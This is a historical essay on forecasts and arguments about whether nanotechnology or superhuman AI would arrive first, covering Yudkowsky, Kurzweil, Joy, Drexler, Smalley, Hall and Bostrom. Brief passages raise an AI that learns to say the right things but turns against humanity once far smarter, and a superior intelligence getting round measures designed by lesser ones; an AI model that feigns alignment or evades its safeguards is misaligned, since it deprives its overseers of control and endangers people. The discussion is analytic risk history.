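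Den Otter and Yudkowsky also differed in their values. Den Otter thought nothing could matter more to a person than their own existence, so a future without him was of no use to him. Yudkowsky had said openly that his first allegiance was not to humanity. He wanted to create a mind that could work out what was right, and was prepared to die if his survival did not serve that purpose. When den Otter said that a delay would at least give people another decade of life, Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived through about five trillion person-years. Ten more years for six billion people would add about 1 percent, which he called a minor fluctuation. Den Otter answered that the decade would matter to the people who lived it.

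These values explain why den Otter insisted on a place in the first group and refused to be scanned, both of which made his plan harder to carry out. They do less to explain why the two men wanted different technologies first. Yudkowsky said he would choose AI over uploading even for completely selfish reasons, and den Otter believed his plan gave everyone better odds. If they had agreed about the danger of nanotechnology and the likely behaviour of an AI, they might have agreed about which technology should come first.

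By March 2000 den Otter sounded gloomier. In a message quoted in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that advanced technologies would probably kill everyone sooner or later. Getting into space looked to him like the only way out, though it would not help much against AI.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 9 January 2026 in an online debate with More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, held by the Human+ AI Project. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the recording, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Sandberg still sees brain emulation as a workable but slow and expensive alternative to building an AI. Yudkowsky was receptive, and suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and carefully work up to an intelligence that could make AI safe. Mindplex reports that he remains sceptical about people merging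 with AI.

In 1999 he preferred a clean new AI to a messy human mind. He now argues that many humans start out friendly, and that people can tell whether they have really made a human smarter. He thinks nobody can tell whether a young AI that has learned to say the right things will still be on humanity's side once it is far more intelligent than humans are. He told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences."

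## Kurzweil and Joy: genetics, then nanotechnology, then strong AI

Finney doubted that anyone could foresee technology more than about ten years ahead, but Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for the first reading machine for the blind, forecast it forty years ahead. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted three overlapping revolutions in the first half of the twenty-first century: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR. By robotics he mainly meant "strong AI", his term for AI that matches and then exceeds human intelligence. He thought robots' bodies mattered less than their intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would find ways to act on the physical world.

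The genetics revolution had already begun. Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, strong AI around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he forecast nanotechnology before AI, but he did not share Yudkowsky's call for a project to reverse the order.

### The trends behind the dates

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to design the next. In his question-and-answer summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, multiplying by a thousand in ten years and by a million in twenty. As biology and manufacturing came to depend on processing information, he expected them to improve at similar rates.

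Biology was Kurzweil's nearest example. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, which standard compression reduces to between 30 and 100 million, about the size of an ordinary computer program. The cost of reading one letter of DNA had fallen from ten dollars in 1990 to about a penny. Researchers took fifteen years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the virus that causes SARS. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would be able to switch off harmful genes and grow replacement tissues from a patient's own cells.

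Kurzweil called biotechnology a "bridge" to nanotechnology because he expected it to extend people's lives. People who looked after themselves with existing knowledge would live long enough to benefit from biotechnology, which would keep them alive until nanotechnology and strong AI let them live indefinitely. Kurzweil, then 56, was taking 250 supplements a day. In Drexler's account, by contrast, protein engineering supplies the tools for building the first assembler. Kurzweil's bridge does not depend on such a technical link, since people could need biotechnology to survive until 2025 even if nanotechnology could be developed without it.

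Kurzweil based his nanotechnology forecast on the shrinking of machine parts, whose length was falling by a factor of about four every decade. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in The Futurist, he predicted that the working parts of most electronic and many mechanical devices would be smaller than 100 nanometres by the 2020s, and that the full realization of nanotechnology would come about ten years behind the biotechnology revolution. But this trend concerns the size of parts, whereas he was forecasting a machine that can build things. He acknowledged in the same article that electronics had already passed the 100-nanometre mark without producing structures that could assemble others like themselves.

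### From nanobots to AI

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has by around 2020. He thought the software would take about a decade longer, and that much of it would come from studying how the brain works. Brain scanners were improving quickly, but he thought the most powerful method would be to scan the brain from inside with "nanobots", robots no bigger than a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the neurons and connections nearby, and send the data out by radio. They would first have to get past the blood-brain barrier, a lining of tightly packed cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain.

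Engineers would add what they learned to the methods AI researchers already had. They would not have to copy a particular person's brain, which Kurzweil thought might take a thousand times as much computing as reproducing the brain's general abilities.

Kurzweil's dates leave little time for nanobots to contribute to AI. He says in one chapter that nanobots will be viable by the 2020s, and in another that they will be feasible within about twenty-five years. The second estimate could mean as late as 2030, which would be too late to help with an AI due in 2029. He also expected good models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, when full nanotechnology would only just have arrived. Either the first nanobots would have to come well before mature nanotechnology, or other scanners would have to do most of the brain scanning.

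Kurzweil's date for the Singularity comes from a separate calculation about computing alone. He assumed that by 2030 the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so the computers built in one year would perform 10²⁶. That is also his estimate for the whole human population, at 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a year's new computers would perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to count as the Singularity. If he had chosen a factor of a thousand or a million, the same trend would have given him an earlier date.

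Vinge had used "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which on Kurzweil's schedule would come much closer to 2029 than to 2045. Kurzweil put his own Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI because he did not expect the first such AI to improve itself very quickly. He compared it to a hundred people picked at random from a shopping mall, who would not get far in improving the human brain even with a complete description of it. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million of them thinking at computer speed would do much better, but he thought machines would need time to acquire the necessary skills and knowledge.

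### The chicken and the egg

In chapter 5, Kurzweil asks whether the "chicken" (strong AI) or the "egg" (nanotechnology) will come first. If AI comes first, it can solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems. If nanotechnology comes first, it can supply the computers for AI and the nanobots to scan the brain. He accepts both arguments and concludes that progress in each field will help the other. He expects full nanotechnology to come first, "but only by a few years."

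The two arguments support opposite conclusions, so they can't explain why nanotechnology should arrive before strong AI. The order depends on their arrival dates, and Kurzweil's trends are not precise enough to separate them. Even perfectly smooth growth in a field doesn't necessarily show how much further the field must advance to produce a particular machine, and a forecaster needs to know this for both fields to compare them.

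Small errors in estimating what each technology requires can easily reverse the order of two forecasts only four years apart. If the length of machine parts shrinks by a factor of four in ten years, it halves in five. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive in 2030, after AI, if an assembler needed parts half as large as Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil calculated that if his figure for the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and he offered this as evidence that his date was robust. Eight years is a modest error for a forecast forty years ahead, but it is twice the gap between nanotechnology and AI.

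Kurzweil admitted that nobody can predict whether a particular project, company or technical design will succeed. He compared technological progress to a gas, in which each molecule's path is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole follows reliable laws. The comparison supports a forecast that computing will keep getting cheaper. It gives much less support to a forecast of which of two inventions will come first, just as the gas laws cannot predict which of two molecules will hit the container wall first.

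### A chain of defences

Kurzweil expected each revolution to solve problems created by the one before it, and to create worse ones.

| Technology | Expected date | Main danger | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Under way, with full effects by 2020 | Engineered viruses | Antiviral drugs, then nanobots in the 2020s |
| Nanotechnology | About 2025 | Self-copying nanobots | Safety rules and defensive nanobots, then strong AI |
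| Strong AI | About 2029 | AI hostile to people | None that he considered reliable |

Kurzweil thought the first danger already existed, because an ordinary college laboratory had the means to make a virus that spread easily, killed most of its victims, and stayed hidden long enough to infect many people. He proposed a system that would quickly sequence any new virus and produce a drug to block its genes, and he urged the US Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences of this kind. He thought nanobots would eventually provide complete protection against viruses.

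But nanobots could also copy themselves out of control. Kurzweil estimated that the living world contained 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot would need about a million of them, so 10³⁹ nanobots could consume all of it. One nanobot would reach that number after 130 doublings. At a hundred seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours, but nanobots travel slowly and would probably need weeks to spread around the world. An attacker could avoid that delay by first spreading the nanobots thinly, until they had used one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. The nanobots could then multiply where they were and finish in about fifty doublings, or ninety minutes.

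Kurzweil supported the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines, under which developers should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also described Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines need copying instructions from a central computer and stop copying themselves when it stops sending them. He thought such measures would prevent accidents, but that a determined attacker could remove the safeguards. He therefore thought the world would need an "immune system" of defensive nanobots in place before an attack. Robert Freitas thought factories unable to copy themselves could produce enough defenders. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but expected that the defenders would eventually need to be able to copy themselves.

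Kurzweil thought strong AI would provide a complete defence against self-copying nanobots. By his dates, the world would have to manage without that defence for about four years. Yudkowsky had wanted AI first because of this kind of gap. Kurzweil instead proposed starting to put defences against nanotechnology in place in the late 2010s, several years before they would be needed.

### What protects people from strong AI

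In the questions and answers, the imagined interviewer asks what would protect people from a pathological AI. Kurzweil replies that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI." The interviewer objects that this sounds like the story in which the world rests on an endless stack of turtles, and Kurzweil refers the reader to chapter 8 of the book.

Kurzweil thought that a greater intelligence would always find a way round measures designed by a lesser one, and he knew of no method that would guarantee an AI's good behaviour. He found Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI useful to discuss but not sufficient. In chapter 8, instead of proposing another technology, he argued that AI should develop in small steps through an open market, with customers accepting or rejecting each one. He also thought, though he admitted the idea was vague, that people should promote liberty, tolerance and respect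 for knowledge in their own society, so that the AI growing out of it would share those values.

Kurzweil was hopeful partly because he expected people to merge with AI. Nanobots would connect human brains to computers, and AI would "reflect our values because it will be us." The order of the technologies therefore matters more than his chicken-and-egg passage suggests. If strong AI arrives before the nanobots, people will face it with unaided brains and can merge with it only later, perhaps with its help.

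Even if the nanobots arrive first, the argument has a weakness, because the human values that merging with AI might preserve include the ones that lead to wars. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to predominate from the 2030s, and hoped only that the original human values would remain influential after that.

### Joy's case for giving things up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had heard about these ideas from Kurzweil. They met in September 1998 in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe, where Kurzweil was continuing an argument with the philosopher John Searle about whether machines could be conscious. Joy was more interested in whether the machines would be dangerous. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy was convinced that it understated the risks.

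Joy's (2000) *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, described the same three technologies as Kurzweil's later book. Until the previous year, Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics convinced him that progress would continue for another thirty years. By then, he expected machines to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec had imagined.

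Joy worried most that engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many." The Register (2000), reporting on the essay in March, also identified this as his main concern. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had generally taken large programmes to develop. Joy thought an individual or small group would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." His argument does not depend on which technology comes first, since any of the three could cause a disaster by itself.

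Joy saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." Many readers took this as a call to abandon whole fields, but Joy later told Kurzweil that he had never meant that. He gave narrower examples, such as banning self-copying nanotechnology and keeping the gene sequences of dangerous germs off the Internet. By 2005 he was a venture capitalist whose investments included nanotechnology for renewable energy.

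### The Stanford panel

In April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy and Kurzweil together at Stanford University for a symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The other speakers included Moravec, Merkle, and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that evolve.

Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed with Holland about how soon human-level AI would arrive. They pointed to the growth in computing power, but Holland thought researchers understood intelligence too poorly to get far. He compared AI to fusion power, which had received billions of dollars over five decades and still lacked a good enough theory. Koza said his evolving programs needed about 10¹⁵ operations to learn something comparable to one second of brain activity. Kurzweil replied that a program only has to learn a skill once, since people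 can then copy it.

The panel also argued about relinquishment. Joy worried most about engineered germs, which he thought someone would soon be able to make in a basement. Even a few violent or deranged people making them could be catastrophic, and he reportedly put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. He proposed following the model of arms-control treaties, with inspections, and making companies strictly liable for the harm their technologies caused. Koza was sympathetic, but Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil were opposed. Merkle presented his broadcast architecture as a way to control self-copying machines, though it would not control germs, which carry their own copying instructions.

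### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and wrote that he often spent most of their public debates defending that view, but he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, so he thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop it. Even then, work would continue in secret, and responsible scientists would lack the tools to develop defences. He thought a ban would also prolong poverty and diseases that the technologies could help to end.

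Kurzweil's chain of defences adds another reason not to give up these technologies, although it holds only if each one can defend against the dangers of the one before it. If governments gave up nanotechnology, they would lose what he considered the complete defence against engineered viruses, which already threatened people. If they gave up AI, they would lose the final defence against nanobots.

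Kurzweil's best evidence that defences can keep up was the history of computer viruses. They had caused far less damage than many people feared, because programmers responded quickly to each new one. However, programmers could usually study a virus after it had infected some computers, and the owners could restore their files. A defence against a ninety-minute attack would have to work the first time because, as Kurzweil accepted elsewhere in the chapter, people cannot rely on trial and error with dangers that might kill everyone.

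Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that copy themselves in the wild, with exceptions for defensive nanobots and for probes sent to other solar systems. He also allowed for occasional temporary bans, like the one biologists adopted in the 1970s while they wrote safety rules for genetic engineering. In the 1980s he had left the danger of engineered germs out of a book to avoid giving someone the idea.

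In practice, Kurzweil and Joy therefore held fairly similar positions. They wrote a joint article for *The New York Times* criticizing scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus online. Given Joy's narrower examples and Kurzweil's exceptions, they disagreed mainly about how much research to restrict. Neither proposed restricting one technology so that another could arrive first.

### The 2024 revision

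In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, but he now puts AI before nanotechnology. According to the book's jacket, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, become superintelligent in the 2030s, and make possible "dramatic new interventions in our bodies." In the introduction, Kurzweil writes that nanotechnology will "eventually" let people expand their brains by connecting them to computers. In 2005, he had expected nanotechnology to be fully developed around 2025.

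Kurzweil writes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity." He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling roughly every sixteen months over about eighteen years, somewhat slower than the yearly doubling he described in the earlier book.

AI now helps the other technologies more than they help it. Kurzweil says neural networks have begun to produce medical discoveries by simulating biology, which is closer to the "chicken" half of his old argument. He credits AI's breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data. Developers built the language models he mentions, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, without brain scans from nanobots.

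## Nanotechnologists on which would come first, 2001 to 2009

In 2005, when Kurzweil was predicting full nanotechnology for about 2025, Mike Treder thought it would probably arrive within ten years. Treder ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the dangers of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for building products with molecular machines. He left open whether AGI would come first. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who became president of the Foresight Institute in 2009, guessed that AI would come first and that nanotechnology would take another ten years. Both accepted Drexler's argument that the machines were possible, but they could not work out a date from the physics alone, because the date also depended on how much work people would fund.

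### Treder's ten years

Treder was responding to Lenat, who had written EURISKO and then spent years building the Cyc database. Lenat had told *New Scientist* that he expected to see a singularity "in less than 10 years." Cyc then held about three million statements of fact. Lenat planned to put it online that year so the public could add facts and correct mistakes, and he thought it would soon contain enough knowledge to collect information by itself.

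In his post of 21 April 2005 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Treder wrote that his group were not experts on AGI and could not say when, if ever, it would arrive. But he wrote that they were experts on nanotechnology and felt safe in saying that "integrated, exponential, general-purpose molecular manufacturing" was likely within ten years. "Exponential" means that the machines copy themselves.

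Treder based this forecast on progress in the technologies that would lead to molecular manufacturing and on his group's theoretical work. He did not list the remaining steps, estimate how long each would take, or say who would pay for them. Drexler had given *Wired* the same date, 2015, in 1995, so Treder's deadline made sense if the work had kept to Drexler's schedule since. But Drexler had complained in 2003 that the work was being held up.

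If Lenat and Treder were both right, AI and molecular manufacturing would both arrive by about 2015. Treder wrote that only time would tell which came first. He wanted people to start planning how to manage molecular manufacturing worldwide, because he thought it could lead to "nano-anarchy" or "nano-tyranny" whether or not a superhuman AI was close.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular manufacturing of this kind would not arrive at all. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would appear and replied, "The simple answer is never." If he was right, AI would come before assemblers by default.

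Smalley had two main objections. Several atoms take part in even a simple chemical reaction, and Smalley thought an assembler would have to control all of them at once. Each atom would need its own "finger", and the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would also be made of atoms. His second objection was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and might not come off in the right place.

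Drexler and seven co-authors, including Hall, published a rebuttal the same year. In 2003 Drexler wrote an open letter accusing Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. Drexler's assemblers would move whole molecules, whose atoms would stay together because they were already bonded. He argued that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom, since enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them.

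*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter on 1 December 2003 with three others from the two men's exchange. Baum (2003) introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. He argued that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and that a water-based assembler would have similar limits. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley asked what it was, since it had "eluded us for centuries."

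Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would let molecules meet only where the designers wanted, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Designers could place other chemical groups near the reaction site to do some of what water or an enzyme normally does. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, they could change the conditions or choose something else to build. He calculated that with suitable molecules, a machine could carry out about a million reactions a second very reliably.

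Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He then accused Drexler and his colleagues of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

By the end, Smalley and Drexler disagreed mainly about how many useful reactions a machine could control by position, rather than about the fingers. Only experiments could settle that, and a few had already been done. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes how researchers used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another group used a similar instrument to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, which later let scientists insert individual phosphorus atoms at chosen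 places in a crystal. These experiments were slow and needed almost perfect surfaces. They showed that some reactions could be controlled by position, but a factory would need many more.

Drexler's first letter also quotes Smalley's remark from 2000 that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are "probably wrong." By that rule, Smalley was probably wrong to call assemblers impossible, and Treder probably expected them too soon.

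### What the US government funded

Smalley and Drexler were also arguing about money. Smalley was a leading supporter of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's programme for funding nanometre-scale research, and he feared that talk of runaway robots would turn the public against it. Drexler wanted the government to fund an engineering programme in which teams designed parts that would work together, as they would for a spacecraft. He thought "uncoordinated science projects" could not produce molecular manufacturing.

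Two days after the letters appeared, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology at five agencies over four years, rising from about $810 million in fiscal year 2005 to about $1.02 billion in 2008. These sums were limits on what Congress could later provide, but they show how large a programme it had in mind. By comparison, the Foresight Institute had since 1996 offered a prize of $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and nobody had won it twenty years later.

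Very little of the federal money was for assemblers. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda for it. According to The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, negotiators made a late change that limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists could already carry out, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies selling ordinary nanotechnology, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

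The change mattered to the argument over order because the original study could have produced an official estimate of when nanotechnology might arrive. Congress did ask for a separate study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, covering self-copying machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI, but it did not first ask whether anyone could build such machines. The law also lists AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the programme should consider.

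The New Atlantis argued that politicians had voted for the funding because they believed in Drexler's version of nanotechnology. One congressman had spoken of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." If the journal was right, Drexler's ideas helped attract funding that went to other kinds of research. The journal was sympathetic to Drexler and supported restoring the study.

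The National Research Council committee that carried out the self-assembly study easily answered Congress's question, since companies already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It also chose to consider more ambitious manufacturing, and saw that errors would be a problem for complicated products. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a perfect product falls as the number of parts grows. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million parts will be perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by sorting and checking parts along the way, and any molecular factory would have to do the same.

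The committee gave one date, for industry reaching the scale of atoms rather than for assemblers. Chipmakers were producing wires 90 nanometres wide, and if the smallest width kept halving about every five years, industry would reach that scale in about forty years, or around 2046. The arithmetic is right, since eight halvings of 90 nanometres give about 0.35 nanometres. Kurzweil had used the same rate of shrinkage to support a date of 2025 for nanotechnology, but by then the committee's trend would have reached only about 6 nanometres, more than twenty atoms across. The committee warned that the trend might not last, because silicon transistors stop working when they get close to the size of atoms, and manufacturers would need some other reason to pay for smaller parts.

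### The 2007 roadmap

Drexler's supporters then drew up their own research agenda. In 2007, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research nonprofit that helps run several US national laboratories, published a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", meaning molecular-scale systems that make atomically precise products under programmed control.

The roadmap proposed starting with what laboratories could already make precisely, such as folded DNA, designed proteins and surfaces patterned with scanning probes. Researchers would combine these into more capable systems and use each generation to help build the next. This was the same step-by-step approach Drexler had proposed in 1981, but with a wider choice of starting materials. The roadmap also discussed earlier uses in fields such as energy and medicine, which would give governments and companies a reason to fund the work before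 anyone had a molecular factory.

AGI researchers were planning their own roadmap, which the Foresight Institute also sponsored. In *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, Hall compared the two. He argued that both fields had good reason to think their goal was possible, because nature already contained something that did the job, just as birds had shown that a heavier-than-air machine could fly. But a natural example can't be used to predict how long either goal would take, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

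### Hall's dates

Hall had worked on both AI and nanotechnology. At Rutgers University in the 1990s, he wrote a program that could design microprocessors. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing from 1998 and as chief scientist of the nanotechnology company Nanorex in 2004 and 2005. He gave dates for both technologies in three pieces for the Foresight Institute's blog.

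Hall gave the first set of dates in a fundraising letter, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. He probably wrote it in December 2008, because he asked for donations by 31 December and mentioned that a series of AGI conferences, which had begun in March 2008, was going into its second year. He gave the second set in part 4 of a series of essays on the Singularity. *Singularity, part 1* appeared on 10 February 2009, *Singularity, part 3* on 17 February, and part 4 before the end of the month. The Foresight Institute announced his appointment as president between parts 1 and 3.

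The third piece, *Nanotech and AI*, is also undated. In it, Hall wrote that the institute's first conference had been twenty years earlier, which suggests 2009, and that the Singularity Summit was "fast approaching." KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) dates the summit to 3 and 4 October, so Hall probably wrote the piece in September.

| When Hall wrote | AI | Nanotechnology |
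|---|---|---|
| About December 2008 | In the next decade | In the decade after that |
| Late February 2009 | Key discovery in the next decade; robots that learn as people do in the 2020s | 2030 or even 2040 |
| About September 2009 | About a decade away | About a decade after AI |

Hall put AI first each time, but his date for nanotechnology moved between the 2020s and 2040 in less than a year. He called the AI forecast in his February essay "blatantly a speculation", though a fairly well-informed one, and said the September dates came from his "futurist's intuition".

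### Why Hall put AI first

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, Hall wrote that nanotechnologists knew roughly what a self-extending manufacturing system would look like, but AI researchers did not know how to get a mind to extend itself. In 1986, Drexler had similarly been surer of assemblers than of AI, because he thought only AI needed new science.

Hall put AI first anyway because he thought it would get more money. He expected robots and smart software to become useful in the 2010s and attract investment, and AI to attract even more as it approached human abilities. Computers were also getting cheaper, so more people could experiment with AI without waiting for funding.

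Nanotechnology had no comparable source of support. Hall thought a major, well-funded effort to try many approaches at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes within a decade, by about 2019. He was certain nobody would fund such an effort, so he thought 2030 or 2040 more likely. He asked readers to imagine how long a Moon landing would have taken from 1960 without the Apollo programme.

In Hall's forecast, lack of money delays nanotechnology by eleven to twenty-one years, at least as long as the gap he usually left between nanotechnology and AI. An Apollo-style programme might have produced the first nanomachines at about the same time as the key discovery in AI. Hall's order therefore depended largely on his forecast of budgets, and one large government programme could have overturned it.

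### How funding had changed both fields

In his December letter, Hall argued that money could also pull researchers away from a field's goal while the field kept its name. Early AI researchers wanted to build a machine that could think and talk like a person. In the 1970s their funding moved to practical applications. Hall blamed the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which he mistakenly called the Kefauver Amendment. It stopped the US Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, but Hall exaggerated when he wrote that it banned all basic research at the department's research agency.

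By Hall's account, AI researchers then built skills directly into programs when they should have studied how a machine could learn them. A satellite navigation device would have amazed an AI researcher of the 1960s, but owning one does not help anyone build the next AI device. He thought nanotechnology had followed the same pattern two decades later. An iPod could hold the text of ten tons of books, but it did not help anyone build a machine to repair cells. Both fields lacked "autogeny", his word for a system's ability to build or extend itself.

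This helps explain how the US could plan to spend billions on nanotechnology without bringing assemblers much closer. Hall did see some improvement. The Productive Nanosystems roadmap existed, and a few researchers had grants for mechanosynthesis, the use of a machine to position molecules so that they react. Goertzel reported that people at mainstream AI conferences no longer laughed at him. In *Nanotech and AI*, Hall predicted that both fields would eventually reach their original goals "by trying everything," even if many attempts were dead ends.

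### The decade between AI and nanotechnology

Hall also expected AI to speed up nanotechnology, mainly by shortening the time between a laboratory machine and a useful product. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI might need only a week to get its first molecular tools, so Hall needed a reason to put a decade between the two technologies.

In part 3 of the series, Hall argued against an overnight takeoff. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to AI. He argued that one AI as capable as one researcher would add almost nothing to their work, and would do better to take a job as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. He then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resigned and spent their salaries on running 30,000 AIs to replace them. If hardware and software both improved at the rate of Moore's law, the AIs' total output would slightly more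 than triple each year. After ten years, it would equal the work of about five billion people.

Hall considered this an upper limit, since progress usually slows as the easy improvements run out, and the slowest part of a system holds back the rest. Growth at that rate does not fit well with a ten-year wait for nanotechnology, because after five years the AIs would be doing the work of about 12 million researchers, and some of them could work on molecular machines. The wait makes sense only if AI grew much more slowly, or if slow experiments delayed nanotechnology however many researchers worked on it. One reader, JamesG, objected that Hall should not have started with AIs merely equal to people, because any computer would have a far better memory and do arithmetic far faster.

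Unlike Yudkowsky in 2000, Hall was content with the order he predicted. He feared that nanotechnology in human hands could easily lead to "nano-weapons but no nanofactories." Critics compared powerful technologies to loaded guns given to children, and Hall saw some truth in this, but he thought that AI, if people built it properly, would be like giving the children an adult.

### Who would pay

Yudkowsky's CRNS dates assumed that work would continue at its current pace. Hall's two dates for nanotechnology show how much that assumption matters, and Treder's ten years would have required a much faster pace than Hall saw. Regardless of how hard AI was, it had the advantage of the chip industry's research and development. By Bostrom's figures, the industry spent many times as much on this each year as Congress authorized for nanotechnology. Companies spent the money to sell ordinary computers,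 but AI researchers benefited whether or not anyone believed in AGI.

Hall hoped that desktop fabricators, small machines that make objects to a digital design, could give nanotechnology its own commercial route. He expected people to experiment with them in the 2010s much as they had with personal computers in the 1980s. Each generation of fabricators would be more useful than the last, and their development could lead fairly directly to nanofactories. Customers would then pay for the work, so it would not need an Apollo-style programme.

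Forecasts could affect the funding. Drexler told Smalley that American progress had slowed because of the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and Smalley feared that the whole field would lose public support because of Drexler's warnings. If officials believed Smalley, they would not fund assemblers, and assemblers would come late or never, even if Drexler was right about the chemistry.

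## Bostrom: which order would be safest

If funding can change when a technology arrives, funders can also influence which technology arrives first. Bostrom wanted them to aim for superintelligence before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people deal with nanotechnology but not the other way round. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2008.

Bostrom made this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), which he had presented the year before at a Foresight Institute gathering. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. His rule of thumb was to maximize the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. By this rule, the best order is the one that gives humanity the best chance of avoiding such a disaster from any of the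 technologies, even if the most dangerous one comes first.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or large factories. Some bans, such as one on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can work even if a few companies break them. But a single violation of a ban on self-copying nanobots could kill everyone, which is a problem for Joy's idea of relinquishing dangerous technologies.

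Bostrom thought people could influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps the order. He proposed differential technological development, which gives special priority to technologies that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant putting defences in place before many countries or groups could build weapons.

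Bostrom thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against one, so there would probably be a dangerous period when only the nanobot existed. In one bad scenario he described, a laboratory builds the first assembler, other laboratories can soon follow because most of the research is public, and designs for destructive nanobots are already on the Internet. Governments would then have to restrict and closely monitor what people did with assemblers until the defences were ready. If a country refused to take part and persuasion failed, Bostrom thought the others would be justified in using force, even a pre-emptive strike.

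### Why superintelligence should come first

A superintelligence could shorten that dangerous period by speeding up all the research. For example, if defences would normally take five years longer to develop than weapons, and a superintelligence sped up both tenfold, the gap would shrink to six months. It could also advise governments on policy.

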